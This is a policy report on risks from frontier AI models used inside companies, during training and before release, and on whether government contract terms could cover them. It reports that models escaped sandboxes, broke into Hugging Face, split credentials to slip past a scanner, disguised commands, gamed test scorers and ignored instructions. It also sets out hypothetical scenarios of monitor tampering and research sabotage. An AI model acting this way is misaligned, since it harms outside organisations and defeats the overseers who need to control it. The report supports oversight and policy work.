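Stix and colleagues describe how a model might start to act against its developer's intent. Suppose a company tells a model to improve AI research and gives it more resources each time it succeeds. The model runs into obstacles, such as slow reviews or staff who want to change its goal. Training rewards it for finishing tasks, even when it does so by quietly working around a rule, and the workarounds become habits. If it also learns to behave well when observed, staff keep widening its permissions. It could then alter the monitoring software,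 hide copies of itself or spoil research that would expose the problem. By the time anyone notices, the company may be unable to regain control.

The full sequence remains hypothetical, although researchers have seen clumsy versions of such deception in controlled experiments. Research sabotage deserves particular attention because its effects can outlast the model responsible. A model that slips bad examples into training data, or corrupts the software that grades the next model, may pass a flaw on to every later generation.

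Delaney and colleagues expect some safety arguments to last longer than others. A company can say today that its model lacks the means to do serious harm, but that claim weakens as capabilities rise. The claim that a model lacks the opportunity holds up better if the company regularly tests its controls by attacking them. In the long run, the researchers expect safety arguments to depend mostly on the model's motive, which is hard to measure because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

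Far fewer people can misuse a model from inside a company than from outside it, and the company can vet its staff. But an insider may have a more capable model, no filters and the expertise to exploit both. An insider who can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, could also tell the model to serve the insider's own interests. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company conceded that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders.

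Theft is less specific to internal models. Delaney and colleagues mostly leave outside hackers out of their analysis, because stealing an internal model's weights is probably no easier than stealing a public model's. Contract terms may therefore protect against theft better than against other risks from internal models. If a developer stores the weights of both models in the same systems, a duty to secure the model that the government buys would also protect the internal one. An internal model can still be stolen before any sale, and it may be more valuable to a foreign government than a public model.

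AI research could also move faster than people can oversee it. In a hypothetical example, Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms currently triple efficiency each year, so that after one year developers need a third of the computing power for the same result. They then suppose that an internal AI system raises the yearly factor to 9. Since the square root of 9 is 3, efficiency would triple in six months instead of a year.

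Stix and colleagues describe this speedup as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling the rate would turn a threefold yearly gain into a 27-fold one and fit a year's progress into four months. Even doubling the rate would halve the time available to test each model before a better one replaces it.

Power could also concentrate in the company even if no model went rogue and no one stole one. If progress came from better software alone, the company would build no new data centers that could alert outsiders. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a model that exceeds human experts at persuasion and cyber operations. The group might use it to gain influence over a government or, in the extreme case, to seize power. This is the most speculative of the scenarios. A company becoming too powerful would not by itself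 meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published more figures on its internal use than other developers, and these figures measure different things. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into production, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Company leaders' estimate of 90 percent or more includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures who decided what the code should do.

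In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." In March it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

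Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. He assumes that a line of the new code is as good and as concise as one written before 2025, which is a big assumption when a model can produce code at almost no cost. Others at METR disagree with his modeling and conclusion.

METR (2026) was also unconvinced by a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to its sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and it faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

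In September, Anthropic introduced an index that rates research and development tasks on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates," doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads," completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

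Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. These records may overrepresent work that leaves a written trail, and a person supervising an AL4 task may still make the most important decisions.

In *Research acceleration*, a post from early September, OpenAI wrote that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern." It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That goal is about the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 26 percent, which is a share of all the work.

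None of these figures shows that progress has doubled in speed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By its own account, the company had not reached the pace in the calculation by Stix and colleagues.

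A large gain in coding speed can produce only a small gain overall. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster. Coding then takes 5 percent of the original time, but everything else still takes 60 percent, so the project runs only about 1.5 times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

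The slower pace eases concern that research will outrun oversight, but it does much less to ease concern about misbehavior, which depends more on how many agents are working and what they can access. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. That low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses some harmful actions.

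People review very little of this activity directly. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to humans. During a sample week in July, around 6 percent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

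### How long models stay inside

Stix and colleagues predicted that companies would keep their best models to themselves for longer, to automate their own research and to deny competitors the benefit. Delaney and colleagues saw the period of internal use before release get shorter after GPT-4. Very few of these periods are public, and their start dates are often vague.

| Model | What the company or researchers have disclosed | Interval before release |
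|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Internal use combined with safety testing | About six months |
| Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model | Finished in late 2022, public in early 2024 | More than a year |
| GPT-5 | METR had access for three weeks before release | At least three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal from February 24, 2026; announced April 7 for selected partners | Six weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | In internal work by August 7, 2026; release began September 3 | At least 27 days |

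The GPT-5 figure is weak evidence of a shorter period, because OpenAI may have used the model internally for much longer than METR had access to it. Mythos Preview is not a normal release, because Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available.

A test required before release can miss much of a company's internal use of its models, even if each model spends only six weeks inside the company before two years on the market. Internal use continues after release, often with wider permissions than customers get, and the company soon has a successor to work with. A developer that launches several models a year may have an unreleased one in use for much of that year, and that model is likely to be its most capable.

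### The post to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of an internal model defying its instructions. The model could work on a problem for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement.

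OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have blocked outside access. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It instead followed the contest's rules, which tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

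The model seems to have chosen GitHub because conflicting instructions confused it about whom to obey, but that doesn't excuse the hour it spent breaking out of the sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited the method. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. A rival's model had thus built on OpenAI's unpublished research, and OpenAI could not make the method secret again.

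In a different episode, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server when a scanner detected an access credential and blocked it. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could have looked acceptable by itself, so checking single actions was not enough.

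OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It built a monitor that follows the work from start to finish and can pause a session and alert the user. It also gave staff better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, though the company published no rate, and it judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and only a time-out prevented it from doing so. In another, it tried and failed to enter computing environments belonging to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention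 over the next several weeks.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below SB 53's thresholds. The episodes matter because they show two early steps of the loss-of-control scenario in a real company: a model that works around a rule to finish a task, and safeguards designed for less persistent models. OpenAI also noticed the problem and responded to it, although no contract term required it to. It was a federal supplier at the time, but even GSA's October clause would not have required it to report the incidents.

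### Which condition fits which case

A developer might sell a model to agencies while its own engineers run the same model with weaker filters and access to the training cluster. A delivery condition covers only the agency's copy. A model condition can do more, because a government test with the safeguards off would show what both versions can do. In Delaney and colleagues' terms, such a test examines means and perhaps part of the motive. Opportunity depends on permissions and monitoring inside the company, which only a firm-wide condition could regulate.

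Suppose the developer keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it to write training data for a smaller model that agencies buy. A model condition fits this case well and could require the developer to disclose which internal models helped make the product and how carefully people checked those models' work. Charnock and colleagues include a similar item, the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, among the four disclosures they consider most urgent. The legal link to the purchase is strong because a hidden flaw could pass into the agency's copy.

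Such a term would still cover the internal model only as an input to the product. If that model broke into another company's servers while producing the data, the product might still be flawless and the developer could have complied in full. A duty to contain the internal model would have to apply across the whole firm. Disclosures are also hard for outsiders to verify without access to the internal models and systems, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

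The third case is a contractor's staff using an unreleased model on government work. For example, an agency might hire a developer to look for flaws in the agency's software, and the developer's engineers might use a model that nobody can buy. A delivery condition can apply even though the agency never orders the model, because the developer uses it to perform the contract. The agency would probably have to write that condition itself, since GSA's clause generally exempts back-office use.

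If a separate firm does the government work with early access to the model, the use is no longer purely internal, because the developer has already let the model out of the company. The purchase condition would then bind that firm but not necessarily the developer. Whether the developer or another firm does the work, the condition covers only the model's use on the government job. An engineer can follow the agency's rules on that job and then use the same model to plan the company's next training run, which the contract would not cover.

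## Training runs and testing before release

A training run can cause harm before anyone uses the resulting model. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers while developers were still training or testing the agents. In the best-documented case, the model mainly responsible was never meant for sale.

### How an unfinished model can act

Much of a frontier model's later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When the task is to fix code or fill in a spreadsheet, the model runs as an agent that executes commands, installs software and opens files on a real computer. Developers confine the agent to a sandbox, but it often needs something from outside, such as a software package, and the service that supplies it is a possible way out.

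Capability tests are even riskier because the developer usually switches off the model's safeguards and, in a cyber test, also tells the model to break into something. The sandbox and the developer's monitoring are then the main protection for everyone else. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the strictness of the controls varied because some of its research was supposed to run with no internet access while other work needed limited browsing or downloads.

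The most immediate danger is that an agent can do harm during the training run. Someone could also steal a model's weights before the developer releases it. Training can also leave a model with a dangerous behavior that appears months later, and the copy an agency buys can have that behavior too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. During many of the training tasks, agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact each other. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online by breaking through an internal software service. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same service asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and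 by May 26 some had reached the internet. They created content on Hugging Face using login credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed online.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert during a cyber test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the service made it fail, and responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered.

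Agents were back on the internet by July 8. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by another company's customer and used it as a base for the attack.

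Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not yet know who was behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until July 20, nine days after the breach began, and it said so publicly a day later.

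The research model did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, repeated one of the exploits and copied some private data to a public page. Both models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

### What outsiders could check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of test agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents that found the board declined to take part, noting in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

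METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked. They had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their mistaken belief about the scorer. In both accounts, the agents targeted Hugging Face because it might have held something useful for a test. Almost any company could hold something like that, so it would be hard to list in advance who needs protection.

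The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and their scope excluded the earlier training incidents and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment but accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 of them. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. Outside investigators have checked the July figures, using data that OpenAI supplied, but the account of May and June comes only from OpenAI.

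In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent disguised some of the commands it ran. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that the agents couldn't alter. Anyone checking compliance from a developer's records would need to know which record the company was handing over.

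### Other incidents in training and tests

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. A developer can fix misconfigurations with more careful setup, but keeping models from finding sandbox flaws gets harder as the models improve.

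Meta and Google also had cases during tests by Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security of AI models. Because the developers did not run these tests themselves, a contract clause about "the contractor's evaluations" would have to specify whether it also covers outside testers.

The next OpenAI case happened during a training run on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which also reports the access. The model used it to query a public chatbot. The harm was trivial, but the incident happened two months after the break-in, when OpenAI had already tightened its controls.

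An earlier example comes from China. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the training of an agent model called ROME. Security alerts led the team to discover that the agent had probed internal systems, opened an unauthorized connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. None of its tasks had called for this. ROME is small by frontier standards, so it almost certainly falls below SB 53's computing threshold. The account comes from the developers, but they had little to gain by inventing it.

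| Developer and date | Stage | What the agents reached | Reported harm | Discovery and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-affiliated team, by December 2025 | Training | Internal systems and an outside address | Computing power diverted to mining | Security alerts during training; published December 2025 |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Testing | Three organizations | Breaches; malicious package ran on 15 systems | Disclosed July 30, at least three months after the earliest case |
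| OpenAI, May–June 2026 | Training | The internet and Hugging Face | Unauthorized use of other people's accounts | Staff noticed part of it in late May; public in August |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Testing | Hugging Face and other outside services | Stolen credentials, code and private data | Linked to OpenAI nine days after the breach began; public the next day |
| OpenAI, September 20, 2026 | Training | A public chatbot | None reported | Public within five days |

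It is harder to tell at what stage other episodes occurred. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. A June incident involved a Medicare portal, but the table omits it because it is unclear whether the agent was in training, being tested or doing ordinary work. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. This suggests that the publicly described cases are a small part of the total, though the number gives little indication of the severity or stage of the incidents.

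### Theft before release

No developer in these cases reported that anyone had stolen the weights of an unreleased model. The danger is still serious because theft is harder to undo than a sandbox escape, where the developer can shut down the agent. It can't recall a file from a foreign intelligence service. A thief could also run the model without filters or monitoring, and an early copy might lack the later training to refuse dangerous requests.

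A training run makes weights harder to protect because it produces many copies. Developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at different points in its training, and researchers use them for experiments. OpenAI's response in July shows how easily a company can overlook a checkpoint, even when it is searching its own systems during an emergency and has every reason to be thorough. By July 23, the company reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack and locked down the weights. On July 29, it found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too.

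The agents themselves are a possible route to the theft of model weights. On July 19, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud services. They were trying to pass a test and had no apparent use for the weights. An outside attacker with the same access might have looked for the weights, and OpenAI expects hostile groups to start using coordinated agents of this kind. The company has since moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the original copies and begun replacing the keys that protect the checkpoints.

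A purchase condition could require a developer to secure the weights of the model it sells. But the checkpoints saved during training are separate files that exist before the final model does. Unless the condition covers every version from the start of training, a developer could comply while leaving a nearly identical checkpoint in a less secure research cluster.

### Habits that training leaves behind

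OpenAI's reviews suggest that training had taught the research model some of the behavior behind the July attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Reinforcement learning is designed to make rewarded behavior more likely, and it did so here. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed their computing environment beyond the limits of their tasks. Unauthorized communication between agents did not become much more frequent overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

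The clearest evidence comes from the rebuilt software service. OpenAI's repair wiped the message board as a side effect. Agents running the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, then found a different way to set up a new one. OpenAI says that reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's behavior. The evidence supports little more than that, because nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained without those episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also used the board, so the research model's history can't be the whole explanation.

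According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine any serious incident. They would ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the misbehavior, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer that launches models every few months may have trained a successor by then, perhaps on some of the same tasks.

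A model's unwanted behavior can be hard to tell from a useful skill. OpenAI wants its models to keep working on hard problems and to find shortcuts that a person would miss. The same persistence led one long-running model to break out of its sandbox and post its work on GitHub. Penalizing every shortcut would make the product worse, so training has to separate good ones from bad ones across huge numbers of attempts.

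A behavior can remain after training but rarely appear in a product. OpenAI found that agents compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging for customers, but the model's weights hadn't changed, so an agency that tested only the finished service could miss the behavior.

Some of a model's habits show up before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and would push ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base. A required test before release could catch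 problems like these, so inherited habits are the danger from training that a condition on the model can best address.

### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI paused training twice. The first pause, announced on August 18, stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

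OpenAI also expanded its monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. That is a substantial recurring expense for a safeguard customers never see, and a competitor could save money by skipping it.

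The September incident led to the second pause, which halted training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models for 11 days. Before restarting on October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the July attack was not trivial.

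Both pauses are over. OpenAI announced the October restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and the research group Redwood Research had reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

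Anthropic also halted external cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Each company decided when to stop, what to fix and when it was safe to resume. A pause also sets a company back against its rivals, which is probably why thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's cancelled release by holding back its own next top model.

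### Safety cases for training

On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Regulators and companies have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries. OpenAI would require one earlier in development, before the system is in its final form.

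The July test shows what a safety case might add. The safety case would have mainly claimed that agents couldn't reach outside systems, on the evidence that the sandbox blocked direct internet access and had passed its tests. That argument assumes the internal software service had no undiscovered flaws. A good reviewer would have asked what would happen if it did have one. Little would have stopped the agents, because OpenAI was not running its monitors of model reasoning on those tests.

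OpenAI's guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, address several of these weaknesses. Under the guidelines, developers should fix faulty training tasks and penalize agents that exploit them. They should store transcripts in a form that agents can't alter and use monitors that can pause a run automatically. They should also track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a run. The guidelines also recommend testing sandboxes by having partly trained frontier models attack them, subject to a safety analysis. This testing carries some risk of its own.

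The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of data about how parts fail, while an AI developer may have only a few months' experience with its latest model, and the next one may behave differently. In thezvi's view, the proposal might not be enough, but a company that fully carried it out would be far ahead of current practice.

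OpenAI has since put some of this into effect. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), the company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models. Its own staff conduct the reviews, and nobody outside the company has to approve a training run. The reviewers' decisions may go to an internal advisory group, and a board committee provides oversight.

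An agency could ask for the safety case when it buys a model, but training would be finished by then. The agency could still learn from it how the developer had handled problems in the run. A firm-wide condition could affect the decision to start or continue training only if it required a safety case for every future run.

### Would a contract term have applied to the July attack?

OpenAI was a federal supplier in July, so the government had a contract it could have used, but no known term in force would have applied before the attack. GSA's AI clause took effect only in October, and its narrow reporting duty would probably not have covered the attack. Its coverage is slightly less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was selling that model at the time. But the agents in the test used a configuration that no customer received, and the incident did not affect customer data. Older federal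 cybersecurity clauses have a similar limit, because they generally protect contractor systems that hold government information.

A required test before release would have done little to prevent the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the main research model and was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack also began during the kind of test that such a rule would require. If the government asks developers for more cyber tests with the safeguards off, without specifying where to run them, it could make another incident more likely.

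A firm-wide reporting duty looks more useful. Suppose OpenAI had agreed to the broad reporting term in GSA's June draft, with a 72-hour deadline. It opened a security incident on July 5, so its report would have been due on July 8, three days before the breach of Hugging Face began. If the 72 hours had started in late May, when staff noticed unauthorized internet access, officials would have had the report about six weeks before the breach.

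Early notice might not have stopped the attack. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand the agents' message board, so their report might have described little more than a compromised internal service. An agency that understood the report correctly could not have stopped the tests, but it could have called the company and asked hard questions, which might have helped.

A duty to monitor might have done more. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI knew what to look for when it did its retrospective reviews. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the test continue. The contract term would therefore also have needed to include a duty to stop, and it would have had to be in place before anyone had seen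 an attack like this one.

The government could instead have held OpenAI to its own published rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law. But the framework applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI could have argued that the framework did not cover a research model under test because the model was not deployed at all.

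Supporters of purchase conditions can reasonably reply that ordinary security terms might have covered much of this. A seller can't protect government data if agents in its research cluster can seize administrator control and collect cloud credentials. A strict clause could have required OpenAI to secure any system with a path to its products and to protect the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol wherever it ran them, including in the test environment. Better isolation to meet that clause might also have stopped the July agents.

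The reply works best where research systems and products share infrastructure. It works less well for the attack on Hugging Face, because such a clause protects the government's data and the model it buys. OpenAI could have complied by disconnecting the research cluster from its products. If it had left the same flawed route to the internet in place, the agents could still have attacked Hugging Face.

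## Research models and withheld models never offered to government

OpenAI never planned to sell the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Other models stay off the market because they fail their developer's safety tests, or because the developer trusts only a few organizations with them. The reason a model isn't sold affects who can misuse it and whether the government can examine it.

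### Why a model may never reach an agency

Developers train research-only models to learn something or produce results, with no plan to sell them. The July research model is the clearest example, and OpenAI's mathematics model may be another. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the company published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI could still decide to sell that model, so "research-only" describes only how the company has used it so far.

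Mathematics is unusual because outsiders can check a model's work without access to the model. Safety is much harder to check that way, since a correct proof doesn't show whether the model would break out of a sandbox. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts earlier OpenAI results, whose proofs anyone could verify, with the summer's reports of models hacking third parties during tests. Taylor, who established CAISI, argues that AI capabilities are growing rapidly but the capacity to check them is not.

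OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, before its planned October launch. The model was less honest than its predecessor, was more likely to act without permission, and relied on external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It had improved on "laziness," which Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) describes as taking shortcuts to an easy answer instead of being thorough. OpenAI seems to have made the model more persistent at the expense of restraint.

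Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In April, it announced that they would use the model to strengthen their cyber defenses before the technology became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. An agency could be a partner in such a release, and a contract could then cover its own access.

A model can also be on sale to the public but unavailable to agencies. GPT-6 Astra may have been unavailable to them for most of September, between its public release and the start of OpenAI's new federal agreement. Anthropic's models came close to this position after February, when Trump told agencies to stop using them, but a court temporarily blocked that order (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). Both cases were short-lived. Such a gap is more likely to last when a developer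 doesn't sell to the government at all.

### What withholding a model prevents

Keeping a model off the market works best against misuse by the public, because safeguards on a public model have to withstand huge numbers of users. In June 2026, a company found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, for Anthropic's Fable 5 and told administration officials. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the government then issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Far fewer people can try to jailbreak a model that only the developer's staff can use.

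When a company withholds a model, fewer outsiders can find its flaws and report them. Public testing programs may not help either. New York's new state-run program, for example, can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

| Risk | Research-only | Shelved | Selected partners only | On sale, but not to agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
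| Misuse by the public | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Reduced | Remains |
| Misuse by insiders | Remains | Remains while staff have access | Remains, and partners have insiders too | Remains |
| Theft of the weights | Remains | Remains until the developer deletes every copy | Remains | Remains |
| Harmful actions by the model itself | Remains in training, tests and internal use | Remains if the developer keeps running it | Remains, including at partners | Remains |

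Withholding a model does little to prevent its theft, because a thief wants the weights, which exist whether or not customers can use the model. A withheld model could be easier to steal if the company protects it less because it earns no money. OpenAI has a reason to keep GPT-6.1 Astra, since it hopes to train future models from the same base.

Deleting a model's weights would end the risk of theft, but it can also hinder the investigation of incidents. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The agencies recommend preserving a model's weights as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI.) A company may therefore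 have good reason to keep the weights of a model that has already caused an incident.

Withheld models can also affect outsiders through their own actions. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that staff had not processed any of the applications and that the model had not compromised any agency systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The harm was slight, but the model reached a government website even though the government had not bought it.

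### The unauthorized access to Mythos

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos to partners is the best test of whether such a release keeps a dangerous model away from everyone else. Unauthorized users gained access in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the release, so the restriction failed in at least one respect. ARI cited the incident in its May letter when it conceded that pre-release gates were not enough.

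The Mythos incident is evidence of a failure of access control more than of weight theft, because unauthorized access alone doesn't imply that anyone copied the weights. A developer can usually cut off an intruder's access to a running model and check its logs to see what the intruder did, but it can't do this once someone has copied the weights. One case is also weak evidence of how often limited releases fail.

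Probably no purchase condition would have helped. If an agency had been a partner, a delivery condition could have covered the agency's own accounts, but not those of other partners. A required test of Mythos's cyber capability would have confirmed Anthropic's existing belief that the model was dangerous, but would not have checked who could log in.

A useful contract term would have covered access to the model everywhere, including at partners and outside vendors. The government was in a poor position to negotiate one that spring because it was in court with Anthropic over whether agencies could use the company's products. A developer that expects to lose its federal customers has little reason to accept new obligations to keep them.

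### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, under its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They allow tests of unreleased models as well as those already on sale. The Commerce Department announced in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also joined. According to Tillipman, CAISI reported completing more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

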